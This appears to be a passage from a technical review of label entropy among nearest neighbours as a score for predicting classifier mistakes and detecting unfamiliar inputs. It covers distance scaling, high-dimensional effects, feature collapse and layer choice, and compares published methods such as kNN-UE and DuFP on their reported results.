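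One default among ten neighbours is twice the usual rate, so the corrected score is high. Five defaults are ten times the usual rate, so the corrected score is low, indicating fairly clear evidence for a default. With a large *k* and useless features, the corrected entropy is close to its maximum of 1 bit, as it should be.

The uncorrected score is still the right one for estimating the best classifier's error rate. The correction is appropriate when mistakes about the rare class matter more. With a default rate of 5 per cent, it weights a missed default 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. A bank that knows what each kind of mistake costs should use those costs as weights instead.

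The correction cannot help when the rare class is absent from the neighbours. With *k* = 10 and useless features, 60 per cent of query points have no default among their neighbours, and both scores are zero. Using a larger *k* reduces this problem, and so does adding one imaginary neighbour, divided among the classes in proportion to their shares of the data. With the imaginary neighbour, a query point whose ten real neighbours are all repaid loans gets a corrected entropy of 0.40 bits instead of zero.

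A third option is to search each class separately, so that the search always finds examples of rare classes. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, do this for language models. They divide the average distance to the nearest examples of a candidate class by the average distance to the nearest examples of other classes. To judge whether this ratio is unusual, they can compare it with the ratios for labelled examples of the same class only. This method uses distances instead of label counts, so the choice of distance matters even more.

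### Scaling and categories

Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 stops salaries from dominating the distance, but it is sensitive to extreme values. If most monthly salaries lie between 1,000 and 9,000 and one applicant earns 1,000,000, those typical salaries span less than 0.01 on the new scale, so salary has almost no influence on who counts as a neighbour. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem, though less severely. Taking the logarithm of salaries first, or dividing by the range of the middle half of the data, is more robust.

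Features without a natural order cause the opposite distortion. With a separate column for each type of housing, a tenant and a home owner differ by 1 in two columns. This adds 2 to their squared distance, whereas the largest difference in salary adds 1. The census data that Shahbazi and Asudeh use have eight such features and six numerical ones, so the categories can contribute up to 16 to the squared distance and the numbers at most 6. Dividing the category columns by √2 makes a change of category count as much as the largest numerical difference. Deciding whether it should count that much requires knowledge of the field.

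Shahbazi and Asudeh compared the Euclidean distance, the Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences in each feature) and the Chebyshev distance (the largest single difference) on one data set with two features. The scores were broadly consistent. This is a weak test, because with two features the Manhattan distance is at most twice the Chebyshev distance, while with twenty features it can be twenty times as large. Suppose one past applicant differs from a new one by 0.3 in a single feature, and another differs by 0.1 in all twenty. The first is closer by Euclidean distance (0.3 against 0.45), but the second is closer by Chebyshev distance (0.1 against 0.3).

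### When there are many features

As the number of features grows, distances become more alike. Suppose that 1,000 training examples have independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and that a query point lies at a typical distance from the centre:

| Number of features | Distance to the tenth-nearest example | Distance to the median example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
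| 2 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 87% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 4.5% |

With 1,000 features, the nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than other points, so features unrelated to the label can determine which points are nearest. Suppose two equally common classes differ in only one feature, where their means are four standard deviations apart. If the distance uses only that feature, the ten nearest neighbours of a query point at one class's mean will all belong to that class. With 19 irrelevant features added, more than nine in ten neighbours still do on average, but with 999 added, only about six in ten do. A 6:4 split gives a label entropy of 0.97 bits, even though a classifier that found the right feature would still rarely be wrong.

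High dimensions also produce hubs, which are training examples that appear among the nearest neighbours of many points. In the same example with 1,000 features and *k* = 10, a training example appears on average in the neighbour lists of ten out of 1,000 query points. But one whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average appears in about 75. A typical example appears in about three, and one two standard deviations above average appears in almost none. A mislabelled hub would affect the label entropy of many query points. Counting how often each example appears in the others' neighbour lists identifies the hubs, and their labels are the ones to check first.

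Real data often have fewer independent directions than features, which makes the problem milder. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured this with the effective rank, which is *e* raised to the entropy, in nats, of the shares of variance along the data's principal directions. They trained an image classifier whose representation has 2,048 numbers but an effective rank of only 5.2 for images of colon tissue and 8.1 for satellite images.

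One can also reduce the number of dimensions. Vellore and Jha optionally do this with principal component analysis, keeping enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 95 per cent of the total variance. This removes directions that hardly vary, but because it ignores the labels, it can keep large irrelevant differences and discard small important ones.

### Raw features or a network's activations

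Label entropy computed from raw features describes the data set and is the same for every classifier trained on it. Using a network's activations instead makes the entropy depend on which inputs that network represents similarly. For example, if a loan model doesn't use applicants' home regions, two applicants who differ only in region will have the same activations, however far apart their raw features are.

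Comparing activations can reveal what influenced a prediction when comparing raw pixels would not, as in an example from Papernot and McDaniel. A standard image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". In the network's last hidden layer, the nearest training images of that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images of that class showed tennis players on green backgrounds. These neighbours suggest that the ball had influenced the first prediction.

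In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) replaced a network's final step with a vote among nearest neighbours in its embedding. A few training examples were enough to explain each prediction, and accuracy did not fall. So the neighbours in a network's activations can be good evidence of how it reaches a prediction.

Unanimous neighbours are weaker evidence that a prediction is right when they come from the training set, because training has already arranged the activations to fit the labels. A large enough network can memorise its training labels and separate two classes even where they overlap. Its training examples will then have unanimous neighbours, although the true conditional entropy is high. Leaving an example out of its own neighbour list does not help, because the network has already learned from that example's label.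 It is safer to draw the neighbours from labelled examples that the network never trained on, if enough are available.

### Feature collapse

Training can also give dissimilar inputs similar representations, which is called feature collapse. For example, a network trained on cows and camels may fail to distinguish a screwdriver from either animal. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level representations.

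The four query points on the plane show the effect. Suppose that a network has learned to separate the twelve training examples with a single activation, tanh(10(*x* − 1.1)), where *x* is the horizontal coordinate. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so the activation is close to −1 for most examples of class A and close to 1 for most of class B. Its sign gives the correct class for all twelve. With *k* = 4:

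| Query point | Radius on the plane | Radius in the activation | Label entropy in both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.995 | 1 |
| c | 4.4 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| d | 5.01 | 0.995 | 1 |

Point c, which is far from all the training data, now has the same radius and label entropy as a, so neither score can flag it, alone or combined with the other. Point d has become identical to b because the network ignores the vertical coordinate.

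Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, found the same thing in a trained network. Their data formed two clusters in a plane, and the network squashed the plane onto a line, so that a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one class. They also tested whether a score based on a network's features could tell photographs of objects, the kind it was trained on, from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 49.8 per cent with an ordinary network, no better than guessing, and 95.9 per cent with one built and trained to preserve distances. The two networks also had different architectures, so preserving distances may not account for the whole difference.

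A network can classify accurately even if its features have collapsed. The two networks classified 93.6 and 95.7 per cent of the familiar images correctly. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that both reach about 99 per cent accuracy on the same artificial data, though only one has collapsed features.

Training that pulls examples of the same class closer together can make foreign images harder to detect. In a small test on everyday photographs, *Don't Collapse Your Features* found that a penalty for spread within each class improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for detecting foreign images from 94.8 to 93.7 per cent.

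Collapse is especially likely if all the training images are of one kind. Every image of colon tissue, for example, shares a general look that does not help to tell one type of tissue from another, so the network has no reason to represent it. Yang and colleagues tested this on eight such collections. They set a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the foreign images and measured how many familiar ones it flagged by mistake:

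| Representation and score | Images of another kind | Same kind, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 classifier, neighbour distance | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2 after training on the task, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2 unchanged, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose network that was trained on varied images without class labels. Without further training, it detected other kinds of image almost perfectly but did worst on new classes of the same kind, because it had not learned the fine distinctions between them. Further training on the task destroyed most of its ability to detect other kinds of image.

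It may therefore help to use two representations, a general one for the outlier score and the classifier's own for label entropy. The radius in the general representation would then not measure how close the neighbours used for label entropy are, so one should also check the radius in the classifier's activations.

### Preventing collapse and choosing a layer

The usual way to prevent collapse is to make a network preserve distances approximately. For some positive constants *L*₁ and *L*₂, its representation *h* should satisfy

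*L*₁ *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂ *d*(*x*, *x*′)

for any two inputs. The left side keeps different inputs apart, and the right side keeps similar inputs together. In practice, designers use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and limit how much each layer can stretch distances. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well did not prevent collapse.

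If retraining is not an option, one can use an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate this with a network that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of a mouse. In the last layers the mouse is almost indistinguishable from a cat, but earlier the two are still far apart. Their rule for choosing a layer has two parts:

1. Compute the share of the variance in the layer's output that lies within classes. Treat the layer as collapsed if this share is below 0.2.
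2. Among the remaining layers, choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy.

In the example with twelve training examples, the within-class share is 0.24 for the horizontal coordinate but less than 0.01 for the tanh activation, so the rule would reject the activation. The cut-off of 0.2 is a convention, though. The share can also only be computed from known classes, so a layer can pass and still have lost a feature that would have identified an unfamiliar input.

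### Checking every layer

Papernot and McDaniel avoided choosing a layer in 2018 by using all of them. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, finds the 75 nearest training examples at each layer. For each candidate class, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label. The candidate's support is the share of several hundred held-out labelled examples whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the class with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's "credibility".

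For a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility was low on unfamiliar inputs, averaging 6 per cent on pictures of letters and 9 per cent on digits rotated by 45 degrees. The network's softmax confidence averaged 33 and 31 per cent on the same inputs. Papernot and McDaniel also found that the 75 neighbours had fewer different labels in later layers. Label entropy therefore tends to fall with depth. Each layer needs its own threshold, because 0.5 bits may be ordinary in an early layer but unusual in a late one.

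Papernot and McDaniel hoped that the method would also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) showed with a stronger attack that small changes to handwritten digits could still mislead it. Checking for agreement among neighbours in every layer therefore does not reliably protect against deliberate manipulation.

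Recent work on language models usually examines one layer at a time. Vellore and Jha applied their class-by-class neighbour search to BERT and RoBERTa, two older text-classification models, and found that early and middle layers often gave better calibrated results than the last layer. They search only among training examples that the model classified correctly. This filter would be a mistake with label entropy, because removing the misclassified examples also removes much of the disagreement that the score is meant to detect.

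The best layer can also depend on *k*. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) estimated properties such as the number of independent directions around each point in three language models' activations, and tested how well linguistic features predict them. It compared neighbourhoods of 10 to 3,000 points in two of the models. Ten neighbours generally gave weaker and more variable results than larger numbers, and in one model some late layers matched the middle ones only at the largest sizes. Label entropy is a different quantity, but it is computed from the same neighbourhoods. A default of *k* = 10 that works for loan records should therefore be tested against other values at each layer before it is used for a language model.

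## How well does label entropy predict a classifier's mistakes?

A reliability score can find likely errors among familiar inputs, or it can detect unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules distinguish these two uses. The *PROFIS* paper, which describes a method for designing drug candidates, uses "confidence estimation" for measures of how close a molecule lies to the classifier's decision boundary, and "novelty detection" for measures of its distance from the training examples. The PROFIS program uses a novelty measure, the average similarity to the three nearest training molecules, because its search already favours molecules that the classifier is confident about. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) examined such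 measures for classifiers that predict properties like toxicity. Laboratories can use these predictions to decide which compound to make first.

Label entropy is suited to finding a classifier's errors on familiar inputs. In most experiments that use neighbours' labels, the labels help with this but add little to the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Few of these experiments test label entropy by itself, so most of the evidence comes from similar measures or from combined scores.

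### The best result one could expect

No score can identify every mistake, because some mistakes are due to chance. Suppose that 80 per cent of a bank's applicants belong to groups where the less likely outcome has a probability of 2 per cent, and 20 per cent belong to groups where it has a probability of 30 per cent. Even the best possible classifier would misclassify 7.6 per cent of applicants. Ranking the applicants by these true probabilities would give an AUROC of 0.82, where AUROC is now the probability that a randomly chosen mistake scores higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The ranking is imperfect because about a fifth of the mistakes occur in the low-risk groups, and most predictions in the high-risk groups are correct.

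Label entropy with ten neighbours would reach 0.80 in this example if the neighbours had the same class probabilities as the query point. The sampling error from using ten labels therefore has little effect on how well the score ranks predictions, but it matters more if the bank wants to read the score as an error rate.

### Error rates by range of score

Shahbazi and Asudeh tested their combined scores, strongRU and weakRU, on 60 artificial data sets and seven real ones, with *k* = 10. Each artificial data set has 1,000 training examples in a plane, labelled according to one of four shapes, such as the outline of a cat. The real data cover two classification tasks with tables of records (census income and credit card default), two with text and images, and three regression tasks. For each data set, Shahbazi and Asudeh grouped the query points by score into ranges 0.1 wide and computed the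 model's performance in each.

Performance fell as the scores rose. On one data set with the cat shape, a logistic regression classifier had an F1 score near zero for query points with a strongRU between 0.5 and 0.6. (F1 is a measure of accuracy for one class that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Five types of classifier gave similar results. Shahbazi and Asudeh also report the correlation between the score ranges and the model's performance for four of the real data sets:

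| Data set | Measure of performance | Correlation with strongRU | Correlation with weakRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Accuracy | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Census income | False positive rate | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Road altitude | Mean squared error | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| House prices | Mean squared error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Diamond prices | Mean squared error | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Moving the boundaries between the ranges did not change these figures much.

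The correlations make entropy look like a better predictor of mistakes than it is, because each one compares about ten averages, and a range with five query points counts as much as a range with five thousand. Suppose that 910 of 1,000 query points fall in the lowest range, where the error rate is 10 per cent. The other nine ranges have ten points each, and their error rates rise in equal steps from 15 to 55 per cent. The correlation between range and error rate is then 1, but 74 per cent of the mistakes are in the lowest range and the AUROC is only 0.60. A correlation of −0.88 therefore shows that accuracy tends to fall as the score rises, but not what share of the mistakes a warning would catch.

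Even where mistakes become more common as the score rises, most high-scoring predictions can still be correct. On the text and handwritten digits, the models' accuracy stayed above 95 per cent, so Shahbazi and Asudeh plotted only false positives. A user who discarded every high-scoring prediction on such data would apparently discard many more correct predictions than mistakes.

The choice of test points is another weakness. Query points with high scores are rare, so for most of the real data sets, as for the census records, Shahbazi and Asudeh moved outliers from the training data to the test set. This makes the outliers harder to predict and more common than they would be in use, which favours the outlier part of the score. As a check, they drew two random samples from each of four data sets and trained on the first without removing its outliers. The results were consistent with the earlier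 ones, but they still added outliers from the second sample to the test set, so the check only rules out removing outliers from the training data as the cause. The main test on the credit card data is more natural, because they simply split 15,000 records into 5,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and it showed the same trend.

None of these results tests label entropy alone, because both scores also include the probability that the query point is an outlier. The closest test uses artificial training data spread evenly over the plane, where weakRU mostly reflects the entropy because few areas lack examples. Shahbazi and Asudeh still found a high correlation between weakRU and the model's performance. But the outlier probability still affects weakRU in this test, because ranking radii among the training examples gives about a tenth of ordinary points an outlier probability of at least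 one half, even if the data are perfectly even. The labels also contain no noise, so the test shows only that label entropy helps to find errors near a sharp boundary.

### Neighbours' labels against outlier scores

Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, measured the two parts separately. They wanted scores that doctors could understand and that work for new patients, whose true class nobody knows yet. One of their seven scores, "*k*-Diverse Neighbours", turns out to be label entropy on another scale. It starts from a measure of how far the class counts *m*ᵢ among the *k* neighbours depart from an even split:

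−2 Σ *m*ᵢ ln[(1/*C*)/*p*ᵢ] = 2*k*(ln *C* − H)

where *C* is the number of classes, *p*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ/*k*, and H is the label entropy in nats. Dividing by the largest possible value, 2*k* ln *C*, gives 1 − H/ln *C*. This is 1 when all the neighbours agree and 0 when they split evenly. In their results a higher score means more mixed labels, so they must have reversed the scale, which leaves label entropy divided by its maximum.

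Another score, "outlierness", compares the density around a patient with the density around similar patients, much as the local outlier factor does. Houston and Cosma computed all seven scores for about 18,000 records from 27 data sets, nearly all medical, and trained several types of classifier on them. For each score, they estimated how much the odds of a mistake change when the score rises by one standard deviation. (The odds are the probability of a mistake divided by the probability of a correct prediction.)

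Higher label entropy among the neighbours raised the odds of a mistake for every classifier. The odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation ranged from 1.78 for a support vector machine to 2.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The latter is the highest because that classifier predicts from the labels of the same kind of neighbours. If the error rate is 20 per cent at average label entropy, these ratios imply an error rate of 31 to 43 per cent at one standard deviation above average.

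Outlierness had no such consistent effect. It raised the odds slightly for logistic regression, with a ratio of 1.13, lowered them for three other classifiers, and made no significant difference for five more. Houston and Cosma attribute this to where the outliers lie. A patient far from all the others may be on one class's side, well away from the boundary, and easy to classify, while an equally distant one lies nearer the wrong class. The query points c and d from the earlier example differ in the same way.

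The comparison also favours label entropy because the test patients came from the same data sets as the training patients, so there were few truly unfamiliar inputs for outlierness to detect. Like the local outlier factor, outlierness can also miss a shortage of data that affects a whole group. The result is therefore better evidence about errors on familiar inputs than about outlier scores in general.

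Houston and Cosma got a similar result when they chose the neighbours differently. They measured how mixed the labels are among the training examples that reach the same endpoint of a decision tree as the patient. The tree splits the data by one feature at a time, so the examples at one endpoint may be similar only in the few features it uses. The odds ratios ranged from 1.81 to 2.37, which suggests that the benefit comes from the labels of similar cases and does not depend on one particular distance.

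Houston and Cosma then combined all seven scores into one estimate of the risk of a mistake and tested it on 4,559 patients with sepsis. The classifiers had to predict whether a patient would die within 30 days. The table compares the estimate with the classifier's own probability as a way of ranking predictions, for five of the ten classifiers:

| Classifier | AUROC, seven scores combined | AUROC, classifier's own probability |
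|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The combined scores helped most where the classifier's own probabilities were poor. They hardly helped with a random forest or a neural network, and did worse with the support vector machine. When Houston and Cosma left out patients whose outcome was contrary to what one would expect from their records, the results improved for almost every classifier with both methods (for logistic regression, to 0.85 and 0.80). Part of the remaining error therefore came from outcomes that the recorded features could not predict.

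In *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, Correia (2025) compared scores based on density, on neighbours' labels and on both. The main test used 4,412 hospital patients and a simple classifier that predicts whether a patient needs inpatient care. Correia chose a mediocre classifier, with 72 per cent accuracy, so that there would be enough mistakes to study.

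Two scores based only on density did poorly. Both are computed by grouping the training examples into clusters, and a patient's score is high if a large cluster lies nearby. With one score, about 407 of 442 predictions fell in the lowest range of reliability, and the error rate did not clearly fall in the higher ranges. A score based on neighbours' labels did better. The error rate fell for both classes as that score rose, but only about two predictions per run scored above 0.5.

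The formula for Correia's score explains at least part of this. It takes the average weight of the neighbours that support the prediction and subtracts the average weight of those that oppose it, with closer neighbours weighing more. Because it uses averages and not totals, nine supporting neighbours and one opposing neighbour, all at the same distance, give a reliability of zero, the same as an even split. Label entropy distinguishes the two cases, at 0.47 bits for the nine-to-one split and 1 bit for the even one.

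The best results came from multiplying three numbers: the density around the patient, the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, and the share of neighbours that the classifier assigns to the same class. For patients who did not need inpatient care, the error rate fell from about 39 per cent in the lowest range of this product to 7 per cent in the highest. For patients who did need it, the error rate fell to zero, but the two highest ranges contained only about two such patients per run. Correia also found this combination the most stable in a second test, with 1,363 heart patients. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the three numbers contributes.

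### Comparing the neighbours with the prediction

Unlike label entropy, the trust score takes into account whether the neighbours contradict the prediction. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) defined it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* as a measure of agreement between the classifier and a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. In their tests, it identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence. They also proved, under mild assumptions about the data, that a classifier probably agrees with the Bayes classifier where the trust score is high and disagrees with it where the score is low. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later described the general task as computing a trustworthiness score from the query point, the classifier and the labelled training data, whereas label entropy doesn't use the classifier.

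Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, use neighbours to correct a language model's confidence. Their method, kNN-UE, finds the *K* = 32 training examples whose representations in the network's last layer are closest to the query point. It then multiplies all the raw class scores by

W = (α/*K*) Σ exp(−*d*ⱼ/τ) + λ(*S*/*K* + *b*)

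before applying the softmax. Here *d*ⱼ is the distance to the *j*-th neighbour, *S* is the number of neighbours whose label matches the prediction, and α, τ, λ and *b* are constants that the method fits to separate labelled data. The first term is large when the neighbours are close, and the second is large when they agree with the prediction. A small W makes the class probabilities more equal, but as long as W is positive the predicted class stays the same.

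For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 normally give a confidence of 88 per cent. With illustrative settings of α = λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the confidence becomes:

| | Neighbours all match the prediction | Half of them match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.5 | 85% | 77% |
| Distance 5 | 75% | 65% |

So the method lowers its confidence for a distant point with unanimous neighbours, where label entropy would be zero.

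Hashimoto and colleagues tested versions with and without the label term, which shows what the labels add to the distances. The tasks were to decide whether a review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which words name a person, place or organisation. For each task, they trained the model on one type of text and tested it on the same type and at least one other. Lower is better for both measures in the table. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The ranking error is how far the model falls short of a perfect ranking when it withholds its least confident predictions first.

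| Test texts | Calibration error: softmax / distances / distances and labels | Ranking error: softmax / distances / distances and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (familiar) | 4.4 / 1.3 / 1.0 | 10.6 / 9.4 / 8.0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 4.7 / 2.2 / 1.5 | 11.8 / 11.0 / 9.9 |
| Sentence pairs (familiar) | 8.4 / 1.3 / 1.4 | 31.3 / 30.2 / 23.8 |
| Sentence pairs from another collection | 9.8 / 2.1 / 1.8 | 37.6 / 37.3 / 35.0 |
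| Names in broadcast news (familiar) | 7.8 / 3.4 / 1.8 | 21.9 / 17.6 / 20.1 |
| Names in newswire | 17.1 / 8.8 / 7.5 | 81.5 / 70.1 / 74.3 |
| Names in telephone calls | 21.2 / 14.6 / 14.2 | 76.1 / 65.4 / 71.8 |

Distances account for most of the improvement in calibration, but the labels matter more for ranking on the first two tasks. On familiar sentence pairs, distances alone reduced the ranking error by only 1.1, and the labels reduced it by another 6.4. On restaurant reviews, adding the labels lowered the average confidence in wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, but lowered it in correct predictions only from 0.95 to 0.93.

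The labels improved calibration for names but made the ranking worse on all three types of text. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the larger number of classes or their unequal sizes. This is plausible because most of the 32 neighbours of a rare type of name may have other labels even when the prediction is correct, as with the fishermen in the earlier example.

The share *S*/*K* is closely related to label entropy. If there are two classes and the model predicts the majority class among the neighbours, a higher share always means a lower entropy. With more classes, the share does not depend on how the remaining neighbours are divided among the other classes. The share has the advantage of falling to zero when no neighbour has the label the model predicts.

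### Ambiguity and atypicality

DuFP, a method for testing neural networks, keeps the two sources of doubt separate until the last step. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents it for developers who have many unlabelled test inputs but can label only some. The method ranks the inputs from most to least likely to be misclassified.

It uses the representation in the network's penultimate layer, scaled to length 1, and searches each class separately. For class *c*, let *r*_c be the distance from the query point to a certain neighbour in that class. The position of this neighbour, such as the tenth nearest, is proportional to the size of the class. The estimated density of class *c* is then proportional to 1/*r*_c^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Two scores follow:

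- ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class
- atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.

If the classes are equally common, the ambiguity is (*r*_predicted/*r*_competitor)^*d*. The example with twelve training examples on a line shows how this differs from label entropy. Using the second-nearest example in each class and the unscaled coordinates, the scores for the four query points are:

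| Query point | Predicted class | Label entropy (bits) | Ambiguity | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, among examples of class A | A | 0 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| b, between the classes | either | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| c, far away, neighbours agree | B | 0 | 0.59 | 151 |
| d, far away, neighbours split | either | 1 | 1 | 236 |

Point c has unanimous neighbours, but its ambiguity is fairly high because the two classes are almost equally far from it. Ambiguity also depends on the prediction. If the classifier predicted B at point a, the label entropy would still be zero, but the ambiguity would rise to 121. Like the vote margin, ambiguity uses only the two leading classes.

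DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights 1 − λ and λ. The best rule of Franc and colleagues is also a weighted sum, but DuFP sets λ by experiment.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods, 22 of which can rank a whole test set. They used four image datasets and two text datasets, each in three versions. The clean version is the ordinary test set. The corrupted version contains disturbances such as blur or typing errors. In the adversarial version, half of the inputs are altered to mislead the network. DuFP ranked the inputs best in 14 of the 18 test sets and second best in the other four.

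Their measure is roughly 100 per cent minus the average position of the misclassified inputs in the ranking, as a percentage of the test set. A random order scores about 50. A perfect order scores less than 100, because the mistakes themselves take up places: if half of the inputs are misclassified, the maximum is 75. Averaged over the six collections, the results are:

| Test inputs | DuFP | Entropy of the network's output | DATIS, an earlier neighbour-based method |
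|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Corrupted | 76.9 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Adversarial | 72.4 | 65.9 | 67.0 |

On clean inputs, label entropy predicts mistakes only slightly better than the network's own output does. For the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.86, against 0.85 for the output. The largest gains came on adversarial pictures of clothing and house numbers, where the output entropy was hardly better than a random order. Ranking a test set by the network's output was also much faster, taking less than a tenth of a second, while DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes.

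Li, Chen and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on atypicality, from 0 (ambiguity only) to 1 (atypicality only). As λ increased, performance rose at first and then gradually fell, so a mixture generally worked better than either score alone. The best λ on held-out data was usually 0.2, but only 0.01 for a collection with 100 classes and few examples of each. They conclude that ambiguity supplies the main signal and atypicality catches errors that ambiguity misses. The weights alone don't prove this, because they depend on how the scores are rescaled, but Houston and Cosma also found that the best guide to errors was whether similar examples belong to other classes, and that isolation added less.

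### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A score that ranks errors well need not be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hashimoto and colleagues tested kNN-UE on both. For the second task, they used a model trained on film reviews and checked whether its confidence was lower for restaurant reviews:

| Version | AUROC | Film reviews flagged or restaurant reviews missed, at a fixed detection rate of 95% |
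|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Distances only | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Distances and labels | 71.1% | 73.6% |

The last column is the false positive rate at a threshold that finds 95 per cent of the positives, so lower is better. Most of the improvement comes from the distances. The labels add less than one percentage point of AUROC, which is smaller than the variation between the five training runs. On one of the other measures, the version without labels did slightly better. However, the labels had clearly improved the ranking of errors on both types of review.

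The restaurant reviews also show why the two targets can conflict. The model's own confidence was almost as well calibrated on restaurant reviews (an error of 4.7 points) as on film reviews (4.4 points), and it ranked the model's mistakes nearly as well. People use much the same words to praise or criticise films and restaurants, so a model can classify an unfamiliar review correctly. A system that withheld its prediction for every unfamiliar review would lose many correct answers. But if the aim is to notice that the inputs have changed, detecting unfamiliar reviews is useful even when the predictions are right.

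DuFP's results on corrupted and adversarial inputs measure how well it finds mistakes on altered inputs, not how well it detects the alteration. Good results there don't show that ambiguity can detect novel inputs, because an altered picture can lie close to training examples of the wrong class. If those neighbours all share one label, label entropy is zero. Comparing their label with the prediction doesn't help either if the network predicts the same wrong class.

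*Robustness quantification* found that uncertainty scores based on a classifier's own probabilities became less reliable when the training set was small or the test data came from a different distribution. Label entropy does not use those probabilities, but both problems affect it too. An input's nearest neighbours tend to be farther away in a small training set, and their labels can be wrong for new inputs if the distribution has changed.
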